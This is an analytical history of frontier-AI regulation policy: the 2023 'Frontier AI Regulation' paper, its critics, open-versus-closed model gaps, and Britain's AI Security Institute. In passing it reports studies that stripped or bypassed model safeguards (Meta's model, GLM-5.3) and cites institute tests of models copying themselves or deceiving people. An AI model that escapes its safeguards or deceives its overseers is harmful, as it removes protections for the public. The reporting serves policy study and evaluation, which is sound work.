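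The third level is the weakest part of the scheme. It lets developers sell a model with dangerous capabilities if it has strong enough safeguards, but the Deployment Safety Problem is that safeguards often fail. The paper calls for developers to test safeguards rigorously but doesn't set a maximum acceptable failure rate. In the example, that limit would determine whether the company could keep selling the assistant.

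### The definition and the figure of 10^26

*Frontier AI Regulation* defines frontier AI by what a model can do, which is hard to establish until the model exists. But a company that needs permission to train a model has to know beforehand whether the rules apply. The paper discusses several solutions in an appendix and does not recommend any of them.

The simplest way to decide which models to regulate was to cover every foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". "Frontier AI Regulation" put the cost of the computing alone at nearly $100 million or more, so any company that crossed the threshold could afford to comply. The paper also used 10^26 FLOP to illustrate a blanket exemption, which would reassure academics and small companies that the rules did not cover models below that threshold.

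To account for better algorithms, the authors suggested lowering the threshold by a formula based on new models' scores on standard tests, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. If developers learned to reach the same scores with half the compute, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 5 × 10^25. Over time, however, the threshold might fall low enough to cover the small developers that the exemption was supposed to protect.

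Someone could also take an openly published model just below the threshold and train it further until it crossed. To address this, *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed minimal rules on publishing models trained with 10 to 100 times less compute than the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, those rules could apply to models trained with as little as 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3.

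Regulators could instead identify the most capable model that tests had shown to be safe, and apply the rules only to models likely to surpass it. As they learned more, they could exempt more models. However, it is hard to predict which models will surpass the chosen one, because compute alone does not determine a model's capabilities.

The authors disagreed even on how to define frontier AI. Some preferred to define it as development aimed at new and broad capabilities, which a law might translate as using more training compute than any model already on the market. A regulator could apply this test without first deciding whether a model was dangerous, but a company that matched last year's most dangerous model using no more compute would escape the rules.

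Shevlane and colleagues had published a definition of "frontier AI" in May, which the July paper quotes in a footnote. Anderljung and Korinek later wrote, however, that the July paper had introduced the term.

The first version of the paper, published on 6 July 2023, included the figure of 10^26 operations. On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to report on models trained with more than that number of operations. The match does not prove that officials took the figure from the paper. The paper supported it with a public chart of past training runs, and anyone else using that chart might have chosen the same figure.

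### The risks the authors admitted

"Frontier AI Regulation" described several ways its plan could do harm, including regulatory capture. The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, so a regulator that relies on their advice may come to favour the industry. The paper proposed waiting periods before former regulators could work for companies they had regulated, rotation of staff within the regulator, and detailed advice from academics and civil society before any of the proposals took effect.

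These remedies look too small for the problem. Waiting periods deal with officials who hope for a job in industry, but the plan also relies on company expertise to develop standards and tests, so an official who never intends to leave the regulator may still see the technology as the companies do.

They also accepted that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that even expert regulation can strengthen established firms. In Lawfare, Anderljung and Korinek repeated that the market might become more concentrated, and called for subsidies for smaller developers and action against companies that abused their market power. "Frontier AI Regulation" also raised the concern that governments might misuse their powers, citing narrow political interests and corrupt or authoritarian regimes, but left open which checks would restrain them.

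Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. A government could discourage this by regulating the models used in its territory, wherever the developer is based, because companies would still want customers there.

Anderljung and colleagues based their scheme on the assumption that only a few developers can afford to build a frontier model. If millions of people could do so, they thought, governments might have to put more effort into rules on use and defences against attack. They left other questions for later, including which agency should be in charge. In GovAI's summary, they added the question of whether lawsuits over harm could sometimes replace regulation.

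Even so, they thought that uncertainty about the best approach was no reason to delay the first steps, because AI was advancing quickly and a regulator would take a long time to set up.

### How the predictions have fared

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the next generation of models could have dangerous capabilities, with a probability that was "ambiguous" but high enough to justify regulation. This is the paper's most important prediction, but it is hard to judge right or wrong because they gave no percentage or date.

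The paper's technical forecasts were easier to check, and several have come true. Leading models still need vast amounts of compute, better algorithms have undermined fixed thresholds, and developers have found ways to get more out of a model after training. New evidence also soon supported the paper's warning about open models. By January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek could cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's published models with less than $200 worth of technical resources.

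## Objections to the paper's proposals, and the replies

### Readers who wanted binding oversight

Soon after Anderljung and colleagues published their paper, a reader complained that they had asked for too little. The reader, posting on an internet forum popular with people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, was glad the paper existed but thought they had suggested licences only half-heartedly. They had not called for government inspectors who could follow a training run and stop it if the company broke the rules, or said which test results should make a company pause.

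Penalties caused the sharpest disagreement. Anderljung and colleagues proposed reserving the harshest for companies that repeatedly ignored a regulator. A reader objected that a single violation might kill everyone, so fines and public shaming would come too late. A co-author replied that no law achieves perfect compliance and that the models of 2023 did not require it. The aim was to have an ordinary regulator working before anyone built a model that dangerous. This approach is reasonable if the danger grows slowly enough for governments to tighten the rules in time.

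Anderljung conceded more, writing in the same discussion that governments would probably need to approve releases in advance, and ideally also decisions to train particularly risky models. He added that cloud companies might have to check that anyone buying a large amount of compute held a licence. He thought the world needed stronger versions of the paper's proposals, though he worried about imposing rules while the standards behind them were so new. He said the paper's main value was that a broad coalition had made the case for regulating frontier models, and that this justified some weaker recommendations. He also thought companies' loud calls for heavy regulation could backfire, because people might suspect their motives.

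The paper has 24 authors, which is evidence that they agreed on a minimum, mainly standards and information for regulators, but not that they agreed on licences. It is therefore a poor guide to what its first author wanted.

Later events support the reader's impatience with voluntary measures. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and no outside standard stopped them. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, so it has reason to stress such cases. But Anderljung and colleagues had also doubted that self-regulation would be enough.

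### Howard's defence of open models

Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai made the opposite complaint on 10 July 2023, four days after the paper was published. Leung and Anderljung had given him drafts to check for weaknesses, and the paper's acknowledgements list him. Shavit, a co-author, helped him strengthen his critique.

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that nobody can guarantee a foundation model will never do harm, because, like a computer or a pen, it can serve almost any purpose. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee has to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The companies that hold the full model can still retrain it, study its inner workings and use it without limits. Howard thought these companies could become stronger than any state if AI became enormously powerful.

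Everyone else would then have a motive to steal a copy, bribe an employee for one, or spend about $100 million to train a model in private. Powerful models would still spread, but in secret, among rich organisations and thieves. The board that issued licences might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard accepted that licences would do only modest damage if AI progress stalled, but he objected that they would do the most damage if AI became very powerful, which was the case they were meant for.

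He preferred to regulate risky uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect that infrastructure better. Securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, he wrote, but much smaller than policing all the world's computers. He also expected open models, whose parameters anyone can download, to help a wide range of experts find threats and build defences.

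In the first step of his argument, Howard objected to a stricter standard than the paper proposed. Anderljung and colleagues did not demand a guarantee of safety, and their four-level scheme would let companies sell some risky models with safeguards. Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But he most feared misuse by companies with private access to models, which rules for products on the market would not cover.

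Howard's warning about concentrated power was harder to answer, and O'Keefe, one of the paper's lead authors, later agreed that the paper should have discussed it more. He noted that the paper had acknowledged the risk, and he still saw a good case for some licensing. He also recalled that when he and Anderljung debated Howard in a webinar in the summer of 2023, they asked whether Howard would still want to publish an AI system that turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the right to vote. By O'Keefe's account, Howard replied that AI is not like an atom bomb. That reply leaves the question open for anyone who is less sure, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

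Howard also saw no need to hurry. "We have time," he wrote, citing an estimate that transformative artificial general intelligence had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. That date is still far off, but his advice now looks poor. In April 2026, less than three years after he wrote, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Exploits are programs that use software flaws to break into computers, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated ones from start to finish on its own.

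Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues work, at first gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. So restricted access can help defenders too. But a private company chose the defenders, which is close to what Howard had warned about, and it did so without a licensing law.

Open models have helped defenders as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. A critic in the same article says the benefit is overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as criminal gangs can.

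Governments can also gain power over AI without a licensing law. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the Trump administration as regularly blocking the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, officials already have some of the power that Howard feared, without the published standards that a licensing law could require.

### Whether anyone could enforce a licence

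In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil on 10 June 2023, almost a month before the July paper, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) pointed out that criminals would not apply for a licence. Governments would have to watch data centres for large training runs, and as training became cheaper they would have to watch ever smaller ones. The cost of training an image recognition system to a fixed standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

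Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent example was an early version of Falcon, then one of the best open language models. Its developers used 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices Kapoor and Narayanan quoted, which ranged from $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that comes to between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

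They also thought licences would make AI less safe by leaving thousands of products dependent on a few models. One security flaw could then affect them all, and an applicant rejected by one company's screening software might be rejected everywhere. This is hard to reconcile with the first argument, because a licence that nobody can enforce would not keep competitors out. Both can be true only if law-abiding companies obey the rules while criminals and foreign developers ignore them.

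Other critics doubted that regulators could define what they were licensing. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argued that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that officials will not apply a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" consistently without clear guidance, and recommends incident reports and outside audits with government oversight. Anderljung and colleagues had also proposed outside audits, so the objection applies to only one part of their plan.

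The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that a delay may still be useful. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the time between the discovery of a capability and its easy availability to criminals an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to prepare. The report agrees that the cost of a given capability falls quickly and that safeguards cannot prevent all misuse. The delay's usefulness therefore depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do with it.

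### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI and the research group Epoch AI have both estimated how many months the best open models trail the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. AISI published its first public measurements for cyberattacks in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates.

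| Published | Ability | How far open models were behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | General | 4 to 8 months | AISI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The general estimates may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, and AISI suspects that developers who aren't in the lead do this more.

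The gap can also be wider on the hardest tasks than an average suggests. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model in seven. On 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average. The simulated network had no defenders, so completing the attack shows only that a model can attack a small, weakly protected system.

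Open models soon did better. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had reported that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot had published its model's parameters in November, five months after Mythos 5's release. AISI judged that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same.

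Safeguards on these models are weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the government testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Finding and fixing flaws early therefore helps less if users receive the fixes slowly.

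These results support the Proliferation Problem that Anderljung and colleagues described, but they weaken the case for one of the remedies. The researchers suggested regulating models wherever they are used, because foreign companies would still want customers there. But someone who has downloaded a model no longer needs the company. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly do not cover open models either.

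Kapoor and Narayanan were right that leading capabilities would spread quickly, but partly wrong about why this would make licensing difficult. They expected falling costs to create too many developers to police. The open models closest to the frontier still come from a few companies, but several of these are in China, where an American licence would not apply. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that governments would find it much harder to verify compliance with international limits on AI than with limits on earlier technologies that have both civilian and military uses.

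A short lag does not prove that the followers trained their models cheaply. Howard had suggested that volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train large models, but the leading open models have come from companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Running a finished model is much easier than training one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

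Followers may also depend on the leaders' training runs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own models on their answers. The evidence suggests that reaching a dangerous capability first still takes a large, well-funded developer, but it does not establish how much compute a second developer needs.

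### Regulating the company instead of the model

Because of uncertainty about training runs, some critics looked for a different target for regulation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its inputs as long as progress came mainly from larger initial training runs. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

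Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed rules that would apply to a whole company once its AI spending passed a threshold, which their sample law set at $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compared this with banking, where products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Medicines, by contrast, seldom become riskier after they leave the factory.

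Rules that look at one model at a time can miss several dangers:

- A spy steals a training method that a rival then uses to build a model of its own.
- An employee sabotages the systems that check models for safety.
- A company runs hundreds of small models together, none of them large enough to cross a threshold.
- A company connects a skilled AI agent that knows nothing about biological weapons to a weaker model that does.

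Ball and Ramakrishnan also rejected using dangerous capabilities as the trigger for regulation, because a company could then avoid regulation by not looking for them. They expected some companies to try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but thought courts could handle this as they do in banking and labour law.

They were equally doubtful about rules on use, the alternative that Howard preferred. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions such as hiring. It defined a decision so broadly that a firm might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media.

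The company-based proposal overlaps with the July paper, in which Anderljung and colleagues described a development licence that already depended partly on how well the company was run. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* lists the exemption of small developers as an advantage of a compute threshold, but a high spending threshold would exempt them too. Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered a mixed rule, in which training one model with more than 10^26 FLOP would bring the whole company under regulation.

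Hooker and Brundage, who both co-wrote the July paper, had some part in this rethinking. Ball and Ramakrishnan cited Hooker's 2024 criticism of compute thresholds and thanked Brundage for comments on their draft. This doesn't prove that either changed their mind, since Hooker may already have had these doubts in 2023 and Brundage may not have agreed with the draft.

By 2026 the US government was considering another scheme aimed at companies. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts.

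Rules that target companies are least effective against dangerous models that trail the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted that they had no "very good answer" for a world in which many developers could build such models. They thought strict limits on possessing the models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They recommended massive spending to protect critical infrastructure, which Howard had also wanted governments to consider before restricting the models.

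## Oxford researchers in Britain's AI taskforce and institute

### From a remark in a white paper to a taskforce

Britain set up a team inside the government to test frontier models and did not adopt the licences that these critics attacked. A co-founder of GovAI became one of the team's leaders.

Ministers showed little interest in extreme risks at first. In its March 2023 white paper, the UK government mentioned them in a box about risk assessment. A central team would monitor risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence.

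Eight weeks later, on 24 May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also discussed disinformation, national security and voluntary precautions the companies were considering, according to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The statement leaves out who raised which subject, so it is unclear whether Sunak or the companies brought up the existential threats.

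The three company heads also agreed to work with the new Foundation Model Taskforce, to which the government had committed an initial £100 million in April. Ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt foundation models as well as work on safety.

On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited a warning from dozens of experts the week before that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics and nuclear weapons do. It also referred to "frontier systems" and "frontier AI labs" without defining either. This appears to be the first official British use of the term, 29 days before the July paper. Shevlane and colleagues had defined "frontier" models in May, and the companies Sunak had just met were also using the word, so officials could have picked it up from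 several places.

Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair on 18 June. He was a technology investor who had founded the concert website Songkick and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes a role modelled on Britain's vaccine taskforce. The chair answered directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary and could make decisions quickly. To limit conflicts of interest, Hogarth agreed to measures including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. The announcement listed safety research before the summit as a key focus for the coming months. AI companies had already promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

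The government had therefore taken up the issue of extreme risks, announced the summit and secured a promise of access before Anderljung and colleagues published their paper. The published paper cannot have caused this change, although drafts and private conversations may have reached officials earlier. Its influence is easier to see in the later use of the word "frontier".

### How Britain defined frontier AI

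On 7 September 2023 the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth linked the new name to the added risks that more capable systems might pose to cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The definition that the government gave that day almost certainly came from GovAI. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) quotes it in 20 words, which appear in the same order in the summary of their July paper that Anderljung and colleagues wrote for GovAI's website. The paper's own wording is slightly different. O'Callaghan's *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats* (2023) has the same 20 words, so the two journalists probably took them from one announcement. GovAI's summary must be older than that announcement, since it still refers to the Foundation Model Taskforce.

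The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) soon replaced this definition with one that had no test for danger.

| Definition | Which models | Danger test |
|---|---|---|
| July paper | Highly capable foundation models | Could have capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" |
| GovAI's summary | Highly capable foundation models | Could have capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" |
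| Government, 7 September | Same as GovAI's summary | Same as GovAI's summary |
| Government, for the summit | Highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | None |

A model can meet one of the two official definitions of a frontier model but not the other. For example, a leading model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon remains a frontier model under the September definition for as long as it is that dangerous. Under the summit definition, it stops being one when newer models overtake it, even if it is still on sale. A leading model that tests have shown to be harmless would count only under the summit definition.

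Officials said they had built on definitions from civil society and companies, but named none. The new wording is close to the dissenting view in the July paper that frontier AI should be defined by new and broad capabilities instead of danger. The wording also made diplomacy easier, because a government can agree that a model is advanced without agreeing that it is dangerous.

The summit's subject was still close to the July paper's. The government chose to focus on two kinds of risk: misuse (for example, in biological attacks or cyberattacks) and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation mainly to other national and international bodies. Unlike the paper, the summit also covered some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities.

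The UK government took advice from well outside GovAI for its summit papers. Eight experts reviewed its discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), including Hooker, who had co-written the July paper, but also Narayanan, who had argued against licensing a month before that paper came out. They commented on the text without endorsing it. A companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, set out nine kinds of safety practice for companies. One was "responsible capability scaling", a plan for managing risks as a company's models become more capable. Companies could use the paper to write their own safety policies, but did not have to follow it.

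### Who worked there

Hogarth introduced most of the senior staff in three progress reports, the last of which was Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*. The table also includes Adam Beaumont, whom the AI Security Institute later listed as its interim director.

| Person | Role in the taskforce or institute | Previous or main work |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First; chair of ARIA, a government research funder |
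| Ollie Ilott | Director of the taskforce | Prime Minister's private office |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Adviser to the technology secretary; helped with early hiring | Doctoral student |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Machine learning, University of Oxford |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research; left by February 2024 | Machine learning, University of Cambridge |
| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | On loan to develop tests of social effects | Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit |
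| Jade Leung | Joined in October 2023; later chief technology officer | OpenAI, and GovAI before that |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Worked on social harms; left by February 2024 | Humane Intelligence, a non-profit |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, later chief scientist | Google DeepMind |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director for social effects | Neuroscience, University of Oxford |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |

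Of these 13 people, only Leung had helped run GovAI or FHI. Gal and Summerfield were Oxford professors, but in other parts of the university. Hogarth's introductions were too short to mention every visit or collaboration, so some of the others may have had looser ties to the group. Two of the 13, Leung and Siddarth, had co-written the July paper.

The people who set up the taskforce mostly came from business and government. Clifford helped Sunak create it and, according to O'Callaghan, was calling for urgent regulation to protect the public. He and Jonathan Black also represented the Prime Minister in preparing the summit. When Hogarth arrived in June, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of about 1,500 civil servants.

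The taskforce's first advisory board had a similar mix. Three of its seven members worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ. The others were Clifford, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

Hogarth measured the team's growth by adding up its members' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June to 50 by early September, 150 by the end of October and 168 by January 2024. He named some of the places where early recruits had worked, including DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations in California, but not GovAI. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff. Its public reports do not name most of them, so they may well include people who once held an Oxford fellowship. Senior appointments are published, however, and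 they do not show that GovAI alumni filled those posts.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advised the government from outside. The white paper had cited the centre's evidence on compute. In its reply to the consultation, the centre praised ministers for committing to accountability at every stage of an AI system's life and noted that concern about risks to society as a whole had grown since March. Whittlestone worked at the centre, which gave the July paper's ideas a second route into government. The citation is good evidence that officials read the centre's work, but there is no comparable evidence that it shaped the taskforce.

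### Jade Leung's work in government

Hogarth announced Leung's appointment on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, in the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). He presented her as an expert from OpenAI, where she had led work on governance of artificial general intelligence, including frontier regulation, international agreements and safety procedures for future models. He did not mention GovAI, but he recommended her Oxford doctoral thesis to readers with "interest and energy to spare".

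By May 2024 Jade Leung was chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute, according to the institute. In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She divided her time between Downing Street and the institute and reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). Her work now extended well beyond safety, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later credited her with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones in Britain.

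She left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also lists her new roles as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which is a different body from the one she joined in 2023, and as a part-time visiting fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

According to the Cabinet Office, Leung played a leading role in establishing the institute and helped to build its research team and programme. The claim is plausible, since she spent almost three years there, more than two of them as chief technology officer, although governments tend to praise departing officials generously. She had less to do with earlier decisions. By the time she arrived, Sunak had created the taskforce, called the summit and obtained the companies' promise of access, and the government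 had borrowed and then dropped GovAI's definition.

It is also hard to say how much of what she brought came from Oxford. She had worked at OpenAI in the years just before her appointment, and Hogarth emphasised that experience. Public documents seldom show which decisions she made at the institute.

GovAI also worked with the institute as an organisation. Its report for 2024 describes joint research on safety cases, the structured arguments for a model's safety that Anderljung and Korinek had recommended in Lawfare. One example was an "inability" argument about cyberattacks, in which a developer would try to show that its model was too poor at hacking to add much to the danger. If the developer succeeded, it would not need to prove that its safeguards worked. This collaboration shows Oxford research reaching the institute more clearly than anything in the progress reports does, though it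 concerns methods rather than the institute's powers.

### What the institute can and cannot do

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, nine leading companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. On the second day, 2 November, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with Hogarth still in charge. By February 2024, the institute was testing models before their release.

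AISI took up tests of the kind that Shevlane and colleagues had described. Its first programme covered four subjects:

- misuse, especially for chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks
- effects on individuals and society
- the ability of models to act on their own, copy themselves or deceive people
- the strength of the safeguards that companies put on their models

Ministers gave two main reasons for testing AI systems inside government. Outsiders could not verify the tests companies ran on their own systems, and some tests require secret knowledge, for instance about weapons, that only a state can hold.

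But AISI could not make a developer act on a bad result. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Companies would share information voluntarily. If AISI found that a model could help someone make a weapon, it could warn the developer and ministers, but the developer would decide what to do.

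Of the measures proposed in the July paper, Britain adopted outside scrutiny and a way for government to learn about new models, but no means of making developers comply. But the voluntary approach let AISI start within weeks, whereas a law would have taken much longer, and it gave officials some of the expertise a future regulator would need.

AISI has since grown into a substantial organisation, with £66 million a year, priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, and over £15 million for outside research. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) describe it as the only body outside the United States that Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, add that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh,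 who co-wrote both articles, was a GovAI summer fellow in 2026, so he is not a complete outsider.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department. He also set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and told the institute to test both open and closed models wherever they came from.

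Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, saw this as a retreat and argued in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that Britain was following the priorities of the new American administration. The institute had removed phrases such as "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public material. Rachovitsa warned that such harms will continue to look speculative if nobody studies them.

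The criticism is fair about bias and discrimination, but it goes too far in suggesting that only threats from malicious outsiders remained. Kyle also wrote that the models themselves might become dangerous, and the institute still studies whether AI systems behave as intended, how to control those that do not, and how AI might influence people's views. The narrower programme is closer to the July paper, which dealt with severe risks to public safety and left bias to other rules.

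In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and moved AISI from the technology department to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office also houses a new AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the taskforce is meant to improve public services and help the economy grow. The move brings AISI closer to the Prime Minister but also puts it beside a team whose main job is to get more people using AI.

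### Access without a law

Two months later AISI lost its early access to new models for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews.

In this case the pressure came from the companies' home government, whereas critics of voluntary agreements had mostly worried that a company would break its promise to save time or hide a bad result. AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it had no legal right to invoke against the American request.

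Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but in mid-November 2026 AISI still depended on their goodwill. Even a British law might not have kept AISI supplied with models in September, since a company facing contradictory demands from London and Washington could obey Washington and delay its release in Britain. But a law would at least have given the company a legal reason to refuse the White House, which a voluntary agreement does not provide.

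## From Oxford to Washington through CSET and RAND

In the United States, the Oxford group's clearest connection to government was Jason Matheny, the RAND president who called for licences in April 2023.

### Matheny's career and the first staff of CSET

Matheny worked at FHI early in his career but rose to prominence in American intelligence as director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for US intelligence agencies. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a summary for a congressional hearing, mentions Oxford University only in a list of earlier employers that also includes the World Bank. In 2019 he became the founding director of CSET at Georgetown University. From March 2021 to June 2022 he held senior posts in President Biden's White House, where he led policy on technology and national security. He took over RAND in July 2022. An idea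 he brought to policymakers in Washington might therefore have come from Oxford or from the intelligence agencies.

At least three of CSET's early staff had worked with GovAI. Carrick Flynn was GovAI's founding assistant director, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*. Helen Toner went from Open Philanthropy to Beijing, where she studied Chinese AI as a GovAI affiliate, and then joined CSET. She is now its executive director, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*. Remco Zwetsloot had been a doctoral scholar at GovAI and had also worked at OpenAI, according to CSET's *Remco Zwetsloot*. He left CSET in October 2021, after three years.

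Jeffrey Ding, another Oxford researcher, influenced CSET at least through his writing. In 2018 FHI published his report on China's AI strategy, and both Matheny and Flynn cited it when they advised the government on exports.

### What CSET advised on chips

In November 2018 the US Department of Commerce asked for advice on which emerging technologies needed export controls. Matheny (2019), in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, replied for CSET the following January. He considered three possible targets:

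- **AI software** is easy to copy and hard to define. Careful researchers would share too little, and reckless ones would exploit the vague rules. Matheny made an exception for products that help authoritarian states with surveillance or censorship.
- **AI chips** were a poor target because a ban would encourage other countries to make their own. When the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used its own processors, and the machine became the fastest in the world.
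- **Chip-making equipment** was the best target. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made more than 90 per cent of it. A single set of the machines that print circuits onto chips cost $120 million, and such machines were too large and fragile to smuggle easily.

A year later, Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, made much the same case, with the same supercomputer example and some of the same sentences. He was more explicit about timing, arguing that if the government controlled chips before the equipment, China would build up its own chip industry, so chips were "not yet a promising target". Flynn thanked Matheny, Toner, Zwetsloot and GovAI's co-founder, Leung, for their help. He may have been expanding Matheny's argument, or he may have helped to write the earlier letter, which only Matheny signed.

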